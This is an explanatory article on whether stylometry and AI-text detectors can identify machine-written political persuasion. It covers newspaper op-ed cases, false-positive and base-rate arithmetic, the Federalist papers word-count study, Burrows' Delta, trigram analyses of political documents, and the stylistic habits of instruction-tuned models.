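# Can authorship attribution methods reliably identify machine-generated political persuasion?

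## What does it mean to identify machine-written political persuasion?

A newspaper opinion editor receives a guest essay and wants to know whether a language model wrote it. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce fluent text in response to written instructions. The editor can ask the contributor, judge the writing style, or paste the essay into a program that classifies it as human- or machine-written.

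Albergotti (2026), in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*, ran one such program, the commercial product Pangram, on a month of guest essays from The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post. Of 310 essays, Pangram labelled ten as AI-written and another 40 as partly AI-written. One column it scored as 100% AI was by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth College. Schnell replied that the thinking was his own, that ChatGPT had refined a few arguments and checked the grammar, and that the Post's editors had then revised the piece several times. Pangram's score and Schnell's account could both be right, depending on what counts as writing the column.

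Identifying machine-written political persuasion is part of authorship attribution, the field concerned with deciding which of several candidate authors, human or machine, wrote a text. Until recently, all the candidates were human. Now that a model can draft an op-ed (an opinion essay by an outside contributor) in seconds, people often confuse four different questions.

### Four questions

For most of its history, authorship attribution meant determining which person wrote a text. In the Unabomber case, recalled in Mikros (2025), *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, twelve words and phrases, including "at any rate" and "presumably", linked an anonymous manifesto to the known writings of Ted Kaczynski. The byline of an op-ed is a poor guide to who wrote it. The newsletter writer Richard Tofel, quoted in Kennedy (2026), *AI commentaries are an abomination*, observes that other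 people have long written many of the pieces published under the names of presidents and chief executives, without disclosure. He thinks readers roughly understand how such pieces are produced. An analyst who shows that an aide wrote a senator's op-ed still does not know whether the aide used a chatbot, or whether the byline fooled anybody.

Editors can agree that a machine helped write a text and still differ over whether that matters. In August 2026 the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller criticised the US Treasury secretary in The Wall Street Journal, then told a reporter that "of course" AI had helped with the draft. According to Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026), the Journal's opinion editor, Paul Gigot, stood by the piece because nobody could doubt that it was Druckenmiller's genuine opinion. Earlier that month the Financial Times had added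 a note to a column by the Harvard professor Ricardo Hausmann, disclosing that AI had condensed a longer draft and that the paper's code forbids AI in the writing process. Neither paper disputed that AI had been used, but the Journal defended what was apparently the heavier use, while the Financial Times publicly corrected the lighter one.

Identification can also mean determining which model wrote the text. Models differ in how they write, and Mikros cites a classifier that told closely related OpenAI systems apart with more than 97% accuracy, although it did so on computer code, which is very different from op-eds. Even knowing the model for certain would not identify the person who used it. For example, *Canadian politician mindlessly reads AI-generated speech, prompt and all* (Beschizza, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Bill Oliver, a legislator in New Brunswick, Canada, read out, in the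 middle of a speech, a sentence offering "a more natural, flowing version" of the section. The sentence was evidently a chatbot's reply to whoever had requested the text, but it does not show whether that was Oliver or an aide.

Whether a text is machine-written is a separate question from whether its publication is deceptive. In May 2023 the Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, stopped partway through a speech to parliament and announced that what she had just read was not from her, "or any other human for that matter". According to RTÉ's *Danish Prime Minister delivers speech partly written by AI*, she wanted to highlight what AI can do and the risks it brings. Her listeners then knew that ChatGPT had written that part of the speech, so any deception lasted no more than a few minutes. By contrast, a paid troll who wrote a comment by hand while posing as a worried local pensioner would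 deceive readers about who was speaking, but even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not flag the comment.

The other three questions concern how a text was produced, so its words may contain some evidence of the answer. Deception depends on what the publisher leads readers to believe, and the evidence for that is mostly outside the text, in bylines, account records, payments and the outlet's rules. The survey *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024) divides the field into attributing texts to people, detecting machine text, attributing texts to particular models, and recognising texts that people and models wrote together. It reasonably leaves out deception, since that is not a property of the words.

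Their last category, mixed authorship, complicates the editor's yes-or-no question because outlets permit different uses of AI. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Newspaper opinion editors push back on AI-written op-eds after WSJ defense*, reports that the Los Angeles Times lets contributors use AI for research but accepts no generated text, while USA Today allows nothing beyond basic spelling and grammar checks. An essay that a contributor researched with a chatbot but wrote alone would therefore be acceptable to the Los Angeles Times but not to USA Today, and its wording might not reveal that a chatbot was used.

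### Four means of finding out

Stylometry measures writing style, such as how often a writer uses common words like "the" and "but", and compares the result with texts whose authors are known. An AI-text detector, such as Pangram, is software that predicts from the text alone whether a language model wrote it. Human readers rely on how the text sounds and on familiar signs of machine writing. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider puts into its model's word choices so that the provider, or anyone else with the right tool, can recognise the output later.

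These methods suit different questions. Stylometry developed around attributing texts to people, and researchers have since applied it to machines. Detectors are used to judge whether a machine wrote the text. A watermark could reveal that and also point to the provider, but only if the provider had put one in. In practice, editors combine whatever they have. Abu-Fadel reports that The Denver Post screens letters and columns with a detector from the writing-software company Grammarly, but that its editorial pages editor is still certain the paper has unknowingly published machine-written material. At the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, a team of two relied on "gut".

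### Which texts, and why length and genre matter

Political persuasion here means writing meant to influence people's opinions on public affairs: op-eds, letters to the editor, speeches, parliamentary motions and statements, articles on fake news sites, and short comments under a post or a video. Several experiments have found that models can write such messages persuasively. These kinds of text differ in ways that affect every attribution method.

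The most obvious difference is length. An op-ed runs to several hundred words, while a comment may have fifteen. All the methods that work from wording add up many weak clues, and a short text contains few. A simple detector built by Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* illustrates the problem. It gives every word and every pair of neighbouring words a weight, positive if it suggests machine text and negative if it suggests human text, and labels the text "machine" if the weights add up to zero or more. A few misleading words can tip the total in a 45-word paragraph, but they usually cancel out in a 500-word statement.

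The researchers then ran the detector on written statements to the UK Parliament from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so any flag was almost certainly a mistake. It flagged one statement, or 0.13% of the year's total, when run on whole statements. When the researchers ran it on each paragraph and counted a statement as flagged if any paragraph looked machine-written, the rate rose to 2.35%, even though they had discarded the shortest paragraphs and ignored weak scores. Short passages explain only part of this increase, and testing more paragraphs per statement also raises the chance of at least one false flag.

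Commercial products have the same weakness. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that three leading detectors did reasonably well on medium-length and long passages but lost accuracy on passages under 50 words. Most social media comments are shorter than that.

Genre matters because a method learns what human writing looks like from particular examples of it. The FTC, the US consumer-protection regulator, took action against Workado, a company that had advertised its detector as 98% accurate. According to the agency's complaint, independent testing on general-purpose text found an accuracy of 53%, little better than chance. The agency alleged that Workado had trained the underlying model to classify only academic writing, and gave this as a likely reason. Speeches pose another difficulty because a transcript can mix spontaneous talk with a prepared manuscript,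 and official reporters tidy it afterwards. Suvanto and colleagues chose written parliamentary texts partly to avoid this problem.

### How to count mistakes

Suppose an editor receives 100 essays, 80 written by people and 20 by a language model, and runs a detector on all of them. The following results are invented.

| | Flagged as machine-written | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 18 | 2 | 20 |
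| Written by a person | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

The *false-positive rate* is the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly flags, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. The *false-negative rate* is the share of machine-written texts that it fails to flag, here 2 out of 20, or 10%. The *base rate* is the share of all texts in the inbox that are machine-written, here 20%, and it doesn't depend on the detector. People often misread the false-positive rate as the share of flags that are wrong. That share is 4 out of 22 here, or about 18%, and it grows as machine-written texts become rarer.

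Most detectors compute a score and flag any text that scores above a *threshold*. Raising the threshold reduces false accusations against human writers but lets more machine text through. In the invented inbox, a higher threshold might cut the false accusations from four to one and raise the misses from two to six. The right choice depends on which mistake does more harm. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) proposes that an institution first decide the highest rate of false accusations it can accept, then set the threshold to match. The paper calls this limit a policy cap, and the strict cap it tests is 0.5%, or one false accusation per 200 human-written texts.

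Suvanto and colleagues show the tradeoff between avoiding false positives and classifying more documents, using real documents. Their paragraph-level detector does not classify paragraphs whose totals are too close to zero. When they doubled the required distance from zero for the 2021 UK statements, false positives fell almost to nothing, but only about 82% of the statements still had a paragraph far enough from zero to classify.

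The table assumes that each essay has a single kind of author. When an essay has mixed authorship, someone has to decide what counts as an error. Pangram and its competitor GPTZero sometimes return the verdict "Mixed". Epoch AI, a research group, tested both on passages written wholly by a person or wholly by a model, and counted "Mixed" on a machine-written passage as a miss. An editor whose paper bans all AI drafting would probably count the same verdict as a hit.

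So "99% accurate" means almost nothing on its own. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, so it depends on the base rate as well as the two error rates. If a model wrote one of 100 essays, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate but useless. The detector in the table is right 94 times out of 100, but if half the texts in the inbox were machine-written, its accuracy would drop to 92.5% with the same error rates. A buyer needs both error rates, the threshold that produced them, and some assurance that the test texts were similar in length and genre to the ones in the inbox.

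### One text or thousands

A detector that makes too many mistakes to justify accusing any one writer can still be used to measure how much of a large collection is machine-written, because its error rates can be estimated and corrected for. The share of machine-written texts equals the share flagged minus the false-positive rate, divided by one minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. For the invented inbox, that gives (0.22 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.05 − 0.10) = 0.20, which is the true share, though the editor still would not know which essays a model wrote.

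The UK statements show how this works when the truth is unknown. In the first four months of 2026, the paragraph-level detector flagged 15.45% of them. If the false-positive rate is the 2.35% flagged in 2021, and the detector missed nothing, about 13% of the statements contained machine-written passages. Any misses would raise the estimate. The false-positive rate is somewhat uncertain, because the detector flagged 3.51% in 2022, when ChatGPT was available only for the last weeks of the year. That rise may be chance, since each year has fewer than a thousand statements. Using the higher rate lowers the 2026 estimate only to about 12%, which still supports the conclusion that machine writing had become common. For 2023, when the detector flagged 4.44%, using the higher rate removes most of the apparent increase.

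Somebody who has to decide about one writer cannot make such a correction. A false-positive rate of 2% means that the method will wrongly flag about two in every hundred human authors, and the flag alone doesn't show whether this author is one of them. Courts have faced this problem with other kinds of expert evidence, and Mikros notes that US federal judges consider a technique's known or potential error rate, and whether standards control its use, when deciding whether to admit it. Editors and social media readers don't have to consider either.

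Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?*, describes one such accusation. On 25 November 2026, The New York Times published an essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert against cutting off relatives over politics. Readers posted screenshots in which Pangram attributed over 70% of the essay to AI, and Harrison Dupré got the same result. Alpert denied using AI to write it and mentioned only occasional automatic spelling or grammar suggestions. Harrison Dupré then tested other work under Alpert's name. Pangram scored several pieces from 2026 at over 90% AI and pieces from the 2010s, including a 2012 essay for the Times, as entirely human.

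The comparison over time is better evidence than the single score because it counts against the idea that Pangram misclassifies Alpert's natural style. But all of those results come from the same software, and Alpert replied that two decades and many editors had changed the writing. Alpert also asked whether authors must now document their process in case they have to defend it. Dated drafts would help in a dispute like this one because they are evidence of how this essay was written, while an error rate measured on other people's essays is not.

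## How does stylometry attribute a political text to an author?

Stylometry's best-known success concerns political persuasion. In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 77 newspaper essays, signed only "Publius", to persuade the citizens of New York to ratify the US Constitution. Historians agree on who wrote most of these *Federalist* papers but long disputed whether Hamilton or Madison wrote twelve of them. Both men were slow to claim their essays, probably because some argued for positions they later opposed. According to *From Small to Large Language Models* (2025), Hamilton, before he died in 1804, left a note about the authorship with Egbert Benson. Madison's list came out years later and contradicted it.

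### Counting words in the Federalist papers

The statisticians Mosteller and Wallace tackled the dispute by counting words. *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (1963) summarises their study, which they published in full as a book the next year.

Sentence length did not distinguish Hamilton from Madison, whose sentences averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words respectively in the undisputed papers. Words tied to a subject were risky because any writer uses "war" more often when discussing the armed forces than when discussing elections. Mosteller and Wallace therefore preferred function words, the grammatical words such as "of", "by" and "to" that writers need whatever the subject. The best single clue was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per thousand words and Madison about once per six thousand.

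They started with 165 words. Some were common function words, and others were words the two men had used at different rates in their known writings. They then cut the list to 30, including "upon", "whilst", "by" and "probability".

Their own simplified example, using the word "also", shows how they weighed the evidence. Suppose Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times. In a 2,000-word essay we would expect 0.5 uses from Hamilton and 1 from Madison. If the disputed essay contains four, the next step is to work out how likely that count is for each man. The simplest model is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of seeing a rare event x times when the expected number is λ:

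P(x) = e^(−λ) × λ^x ÷ x!

For four uses this comes to 0.00158 for Hamilton and 0.0153 for Madison. The count is about ten times more likely if Madison wrote the essay, and this factor of ten is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating beliefs on evidence, then says:

final odds = initial odds × likelihood ratio

A historian who began with even odds should now think Madison ten times as likely as Hamilton to be the author, while one who began at 999 to 1 for Hamilton should still favour Hamilton, at about 100 to 1. A single word rarely settles authorship, but the ratios for 30 words multiply together, and the product can outweigh almost any starting opinion.

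Multiplying is valid only if the words occur independently, and in general they don't. Nerbonne (2007), in *The Exact Analysis of Text*, an introduction to a reissue of the book, credits Mosteller and Wallace with measuring how badly this assumption failed, which many later users of the technique have not done. They estimated that correcting for it would reduce the logarithm of the odds by about 9%. The choice of model for the word counts mattered much more. Some words come in bursts, and the Poisson distribution overstates the evidence from a burst. Switching to a distribution that allows for bursts cut the odds for one Hamilton essay by a factor of 22,000, without changing the attribution.

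The more cautious model correctly attributed all 98 texts of known authorship. This was an easy test, because the same texts had helped to set the word rates. In a simpler parallel analysis, Mosteller and Wallace chose words using about half of the known texts and tested them on the rest. The gap between Hamilton's and Madison's average scores shrank from 6.9 standard deviations to 4.5, but the two sets of scores did not overlap.

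Mosteller and Wallace concluded that Madison wrote all twelve disputed papers. Their weakest case was No. 55, with odds of 80 to 1 for Madison after their corrections, followed by No. 56 at 800 to 1. The attribution of No. 55 is open to some doubt, since the simpler analysis leaned slightly towards Hamilton. David Hoover, who has published tests of stylometric methods, also wrote in a mailing-list thread, *Question on sample size* (Evans, 2018), that his own attempts almost always attributed No. 55 to Hamilton.

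For the other papers, the calculated odds ran to thousands or millions to one, but Mosteller and Wallace did not take these at face value. Their model assumed that either Hamilton or Madison had written each paper alone, in his usual way. Hamilton might instead have written a draft that Madison heavily revised, or someone might have miscalculated. Mosteller and Wallace thought heavy revision unlikely, but judged that, given such possibilities, even odds of thousands to one might be "a bit extreme".

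Light editing can also affect attribution. The newspaper version of No. 58 contained an "upon" that the book edition dropped, and Mosteller and Wallace had worked mainly from the book. Restoring the word would divide the odds for Madison by about 16. Those odds were so large that this made no practical difference, but with an 800-word op-ed and weaker evidence, a copy editor who changed "upon" to "on" could change the attribution.

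### Burrows' Delta

Mosteller and Wallace chose which words to count in order to distinguish two particular men, and said that identifying one author among many still needed new ideas. The literary scholar John Burrows later proposed a much simpler measure, called Delta, that works with any number of candidates. Hoover's *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'* describes how Burrows first demonstrated it by comparing verse by 25 poets of the English Restoration, using the 150 most frequent words in the whole collection.

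The first step is to count how often each of those words occurs in the unknown text and in each candidate's known writing, as a percentage of all words. The second is to convert each percentage into a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the average for the collection:

z = (frequency in this text − average frequency) ÷ standard deviation

Delta is then the average gap between the two sets of z-scores, ignoring the sign. For n frequent words:

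Delta = (1 ÷ n) × the sum of |z(text) − z(candidate)| over the n words

The candidate with the smallest Delta is the proposed author. The invented three-word example below gives percentages, with z-scores in brackets.

| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Unknown text | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 6.0 | 0.5 | 6.5 (+1) | 6.25 (+0.5) | 5.5 (−1) |
| of | 3.0 | 0.4 | 3.4 (+1) | 3.2 (+0.5) | 3.0 (0) |
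| but | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 (−1) | 0.45 (−0.5) | 0.6 (+1) |

Candidate A's z-scores differ from the unknown text's by 0.5 on every word, so Delta for A is 0.5. Candidate B's differ by 2, 1 and 2, so Delta for B is 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.67. The method attributes the text to A.

The z-scores stop the most common words from dominating the sum. Candidate B differs from the unknown text by one percentage point on "the" and only 0.2 points on "but", yet both words add 2 to the sum because writers in this collection vary much less in their use of "but". Burrows wanted to treat all the words as "markers of potentially equal power". *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution* (Evert, Proisl and colleagues, 2015) quotes this phrase from his original paper and reports that, without z-scores, words beyond about the hundredth most frequent contribute almost nothing.

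Counts of words like "the" and "but" can help identify an author partly because they depend on how a writer builds sentences. The Computational Stylistics Group, a team of stylometry researchers, describes an experiment that replaced each word in Anne Brontë's novel *Agnes Grey* with a random word from Thackeray that was the same part of speech. Delta grouped the resulting nonsense with Brontë's novels when it used only a short list of the most frequent words, but with Thackeray's when it used a long list, which includes many more words about the subject matter.

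The length of the word list matters, and there is no agreed rule for choosing it. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) notes that stylometry has no standard list of function words, and that researchers often use the 100 or 200 most frequent words in their collection. Evert and colleagues tried lists of 10 to 10,000 words on novels in English, French and German, and concluded that nobody can know the best length in advance. A variant called Cosine Delta, which compares the overall pattern of two texts' z-scores, was less sensitive to list length and grouped most of the novels correctly by author.

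Researchers still use and refine Delta. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, tested two new versions on literature in four languages and showed how to break any Delta distance down into the contribution of each word. Someone accused of ghostwriting would find a list of these contributions easier to contest than a single number.

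### The nearest candidate may be innocent

If we remove candidate A from the example, Delta attributes the text to B, because B is now the nearest candidate. The calculation has no "none of these" option, so if an aide who isn't on the list wrote the unknown text, Delta will still name one of the candidates.

The Computational Stylistics Group reports a test of this mistake. The researchers ran Delta on Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* but left all of Wilde's other work out of the comparison. Delta ranked Thomas Hardy first.

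As a remedy, they repeated the comparison 1,000 times, each time with a randomly chosen number of frequent words, and recorded how much each candidate's distance varied. When the true author was among the candidates, as with Trollope's *Phineas Finn*, that author's range of distances did not overlap with anyone else's. For *Dorian Gray*, the ranges for the top three candidates overlapped, and the procedure divided the probability among John Galsworthy (54%), Hardy (35%) and Charlotte Brontë (11%). Such a spread is a useful warning that the true author may be missing, but the percentages are misleading because they add up to 100% and leave no probability for Wilde.

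Another option is to set a maximum distance and name no candidate beyond it. In *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta*, Stein and Argamon propose testing methods by deliberately leaving out some true authors and counting how often the method wrongly names a known author. Neither remedy helps much if the true author writes very much like someone on the list, as two aides trained in the same office might.

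### Sequences of three characters

The other standard feature is the character trigram, a sequence of three consecutive characters, counting spaces and punctuation. The phrase "the tax" contains five trigrams: "the", "he_", "e_t", "_ta" and "tax", where the underscore marks a space. Software counts every trigram in a document and compares their frequencies with those in other documents.

Character trigrams (three-character sequences) pick up habits that a list of whole words misses, such as spelling preferences, punctuation and word endings. They also give more data per page, since a text has several times as many characters as words. Short character sequences also tolerate errors in the text. The Computational Stylistics Group replaced random letters in English novels to imitate bad scanning, and attribution with four-character sequences still worked until about 40% of the letters were wrong.

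Trigrams have a drawback for political texts because they also pick up subject and formatting. An economist's op-eds will often contain the word "tax" whoever drafts them, and a tweet with a link contains the characters of a web address. A study that finds different trigrams in two groups of documents still has to show that the authors differ, and not just the topics or formatting.

### Six collections of political documents

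Most of the evidence for these methods comes from novels. Iakovlev and Littvay (2026), in *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry*, applied trigrams and Delta to six collections of political documents, most of which came with some independent information about how they were produced. (Their introduction says that Mosteller and Wallace identified Hamilton as the author of the twelve disputed papers. This is a slip, since they identified Madison.)

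For the trigram analysis, the researchers used a program called UMAP, which turns each document's several hundred trigram frequencies into a point on a flat map. It is designed to place similar documents near one another, without using any information about who wrote them. They then coloured the points by author to see whether each author's documents were close together.

They summarised the result with a statistic called the silhouette. For one document, let a be its average distance from the same author's other documents, and b its average distance from the documents of the nearest other author. Then:

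silhouette = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

If a document lies 5 units from its own group on average and 10 from the nearest other group, its silhouette is 0.5. A value near 1 means the document is much closer to its own group than to any other, 0 means it is on the border, and a negative value means it is closer to another group. The reported figure is the average over all labelled documents, so +0.47 does not mean the method got 47% of them right.

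**Congressional analysts.** The Congressional Research Service writes policy reports for members of the US Congress, and many name a single analyst as the author. On a map of 167 short reports about American law, the seven most prolific analysts had a silhouette of +0.47, the clearest separation in the study. When the researchers pooled all report formats, for a total of 1,109 reports by 282 analysts, the eight most prolific still had a silhouette of +0.41. These analysts had the most text, so the results are little evidence of how well the method would work for someone who had written only two reports.

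The map might have grouped reports by topic instead of author, because 27 of the 29 short reports by one analyst, Keith Bea, dealt with emergencies and disasters, and another analyst wrote almost entirely about the congressional budget. To test this, Iakovlev and Littvay relabelled the points on the pooled map by topic. The silhouette fell to −0.31, meaning reports on the same topic did not cluster.

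A further check, which did not use the map, measured how similar trigram frequencies were across 942 reports by 36 analysts who had each written on several topics. On a scale where 1 means identical proportions, reports by the same analyst on different topics averaged 0.83, compared with 0.72 for reports by different analysts on the same topic. Reports that shared neither author nor topic averaged 0.70, so a shared topic added only 0.02 while a shared author added 0.13. This is the best evidence in the paper that trigrams can track a writer across subjects.

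Format interfered with attribution more than topic did. On the pooled map, several analysts' reports split into two or more clusters, most plausibly because long and short reports used different templates. Someone who saw the map without the names might have mistaken one analyst for two.

The 886 Hungarian ombudsman reports all appeared under the same commissioner's name, but each also names the staff member who drafted it. On a map of the reports' styles, those by several of the eight most prolific drafters formed clear clusters, while those by others were scattered. The method therefore works in Hungarian and detects the drafter's style rather than the commissioner's, although some writers have much more distinctive habits than others.

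During the 2016 campaign, Donald Trump's account posted from two kinds of phone, and earlier analysts had concluded that Trump usually used the Android and his staff used the iPhone. Iakovlev and Littvay collected 4,000 tweets and grouped them by device. The silhouette score, which measures how well groups separate, was 0.21. It dropped to 0.09 when they removed web links, and to 0.08 when they also removed hashtags. So most of the separation came from iPhone tweets containing more promotional formatting.

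Delta separated the phones almost perfectly when the researchers combined tweets into blocks of 50. But the iPhone's share of the account's tweets rose from 2% at the launch of the campaign to over 70% by Election Day, so comparing the phones also means comparing early tweets with late ones. Staff also imitated Trump's manner, including his nicknames for opponents. The researchers write in their discussion that stylometry can separate a politician's own tweets from those of staff, but these results do not fully support that claim. They show two kinds of post that only partly correspond to different writers.

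The researchers watched recordings of 23 of Trump's campaign speeches and noted that he used a teleprompter in 14. On the trigram map, the scripted and improvised speeches occupied separate areas. The scripted speeches nearest the improvised group were those in which Trump had often left the script. The most extreme case was the election-eve rally in Grand Rapids, Michigan, where teleprompters were present but Trump improvised almost everything. The researchers had coded the videos before running the analysis, so this agreement is good evidence that the map reflects how closely Trump followed the text.

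The scripted speeches did not split into smaller groups, so the individual speechwriters could not be told apart. This is possibly because colleagues edited one another's drafts, each writer had supplied too little text, or Trump's delivery covered up the differences. Fourteen speeches are also very few for such a test. The failure matters because investigators of political texts often want to identify ghostwriters.

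The last collection contained 466 speeches that Viktor Orbán gave as prime minister of Hungary, with no record of who drafted them. The map showed no stable groups, but Orbán may still have had several speechwriters. The ombudsman reports show that the Hungarian language alone doesn't explain the result. Iakovlev and Littvay suggest that the language, spoken delivery and heavy editing together hid any differences.

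### When an attribution deserves trust

How much text an attribution needs depends on the writer. The Computational Stylistics Group reports that Delta misattributed more than 60% of 1,000-word samples from 63 English novels, and that results were poor below about 5,000 words. Eder, in *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution*, later partly revised this finding by testing novels one at a time against a collection by 33 authors. Fewer than 2,000 words were enough for Henry James's *The Ambassadors*, while Robert Louis Stevenson's *Catriona* was not attributed to Stevenson at any length. Nobody knows beforehand whether an anonymous text will be easy or hard to attribute. Eder suggests drawing many random samples from it, because the attribution is unsafe if they point to different authors.

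Several of the disputed *Federalist* papers are shorter than 2,000 words, but Mosteller and Wallace could still attribute them because they had only two candidates, about 94,000 words by one and 114,000 by the other, and a list of words chosen to tell those two apart. An opinion editor with an 800-word essay from a new contributor has none of these advantages. Attributing a short op-ed may still be possible, since Hoover has had good results with texts of 500 words and even fewer, but he too finds that results usually get worse as samples get shorter.

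The samples also have to resemble the disputed text. Stein and Argamon conclude from the mathematics of Delta that it should compare only documents of the same well-defined type. Delta separated Trump's scripted speeches from his improvised ones almost perfectly, so an analyst who used his improvised rally speeches as the sample of his style could easily conclude that somebody else had given the scripted ones.

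It is hard to find samples that the candidate is known to have written. Using the Hungarian commissioner's published reports as samples of the commissioner's own prose would have meant measuring the habits of 75 staff members. A senator's earlier op-eds have the same problem if aides drafted them. A new op-ed that matches them may come from the same office, but the match doesn't show that the senator wrote either. Private emails or handwritten drafts would be safer evidence of authorship, although they belong to a different genre.

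Finally, the true author has to be on the list of candidates, and that list has to come from evidence outside the text. For the disputed *Federalist* papers, historical records had narrowed the list to two people before stylometric analysis began. For a politician's op-ed, the list might have to include the politician, several aides, an outside consultant and, now, one or more language models, and each would need enough comparable writing to measure.

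## Can stylometry tell machine writing from human writing?

Collecting writing samples is much easier when the suspect is a language model. An investigator may find only three articles that a senator's aide certainly wrote, but anyone can have a chatbot produce a thousand op-eds in an afternoon. It is less clear what an investigator can learn from those op-eds, because a model is not an author in the sense that Madison was.

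Chatbots have habits of style. An article in Scientific American calls them idiolects, the linguistic term for one person's way of using a language, and notes that they may change with updates and new versions. They also vary with the request. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) reports that the prompt, the surrounding instructions and the settings for choosing words all affect attempts to trace a text to its model. So a thousand op-eds written from a bare request may be poor samples of what the same chatbot writes when asked for a sarcastic column and given three old columns to copy.

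The other difference is that millions of people use the same model. Attributing a *Federalist* paper to Madison identified the person responsible, but attributing a letter to ChatGPT doesn't show which user produced it. Having a model rewrite a text also makes the user's own style harder to detect. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises a study in which Zhivar Sourati and colleagues had three older models rewrite thousands of human texts. The rewriting reduced the variation in writing complexity by 21–50%, although the meaning usually changed very little. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) tried to match rewritten personal stories to their originals by style alone, and failed for more than 85% of them. The stories averaged only 244 words and the comparison used a few coarse measures, so a better method might match more.

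### Habits of instruction-tuned models

A chatbot starts as a base model, which has learned only to continue a text. Its maker then trains it to answer questions and carry out requests, which is called instruction tuning. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) compared human writers with six models, including base and instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.

The researchers took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 human texts, ranging from academic articles to TV scripts. They gave each model the first passage and asked it to write 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared the model's text with the human author's second passage, measuring 66 grammatical and rhetorical features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber. The table shows some of the differences for OpenAI's GPT-4o, with invented examples.

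| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate compared with human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "The minister resigned, *citing ill health*." | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "*That taxes will rise* is certain." | 2.6 times |
| Nominalisation (a noun formed from a verb or adjective) | "the *reduction* of poverty" | 2.1 times |
| Phrasal coordination | "*schools and hospitals*" | 1.9 times |
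| Passive with no agent | "Mistakes *were made*." | about half |

The result is dense, noun-heavy prose. The instruction-tuned Llama models wrote in a similar style, while the base versions used these features at rates closer to human ones. Larger models were no more human-like than smaller ones. The style therefore seems to come mainly from instruction tuning, not from a lack of ability, but companies publish too little about that process to show which part is responsible.

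Some individual words were even more distinctive. GPT-4o used "tapestry" about 155 times as often as the human writers did, and the word appeared in 23% of its passages. But a list of such words doesn't reliably transfer from one model to another. For the instruction-tuned Llama models, the most overused word was "unease".

A classifier that used only the 66 features identified the correct source, out of the six models and the human writers, for 66% of passages, compared with 14% for guessing. When it was wrong, it had usually confused two sizes of the same model. It labelled 4.2% of machine passages as human and 9.8% of human passages as machine-written. These results are good evidence that the styles differ, but the error rates are too high to justify accusing anyone. In the editor's hypothetical inbox of 80 human and 20 machine essays, the classifier would flag about 27 essays as machine-written,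 and about eight of those would be human.

Accuracy also depended on genre. Classifiers that only had to separate human writing from one model's writing were typically right 93–98% of the time, even on a second collection of texts. Their accuracy dropped sharply on abstracts of scientific papers, some written by the older GPT-3.5, and the classifiers trained on base-model text did no better than chance on these abstracts.

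Essays are closer to opinion writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with a model contained half as many pronouns as essays people wrote themselves, 14% more nouns and a third more adjectives. The researchers link the drop in pronouns to a loss of first-person argument from experience. Even when the model was supposed to make minimal edits, pronouns fell by 31–56%, whereas people revising essays typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. A contributor who asks a chatbot only to polish a draft may therefore get back an essay in a recognisably machine-like style.

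### Near-perfect scores on encyclopedia entries

*Stylometry recognizes human and LLM-generated texts in short samples* (Przystalski, Argasiński and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher accuracy on an easier task. The researchers collected the opening sentences of 2,424 Wikipedia articles and asked six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Llama 3, Orca and Falcon) to describe the same subjects in ten sentences. The models received only the name of each subject.

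The researchers measured each text with two sets of features. One had 196 features covering grammar, vocabulary and punctuation. The other had 3,000, mostly the frequencies of words, parts of speech and short sequences of either. The researchers then trained a program called LightGBM to classify the texts. It builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. They put all texts on the same subject in either the training data or the test data, so the program couldn't classify test texts by matching them to subjects from its training.

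When half the texts came from Wikipedia and half from GPT-4, the program was right 94% of the time with the smaller feature set and 98% with the larger. GPT-4 was the hardest of the six models to tell from Wikipedia. With all seven sources at once, the program scored 0.72 with the smaller set and 0.87 with the larger on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Using the larger set, it correctly labelled 98% of the Wikipedia texts and between 83% and 96% of the texts from each model.

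The researchers calculated how much each feature contributed to each classification. Wikipedia's texts contained more names, dates and other numbers. GPT-4 overused "significant", "notable" and "despite", and its grammar varied less from one text to the next. In the seven-way task, stray spaces helped identify Llama 2's texts, but tidying the text would remove them.

Opinion writing is harder to classify. Names and dates are a strong clue to human authorship in an encyclopedia, where human editors include many of them, but a human columnist may use very few. Columnists also try not to sound like one another, whereas encyclopedia entries share a plain, partly formulaic style. All six models are now out of date, and the researchers gave them simple prompts that didn't ask for a particular voice.

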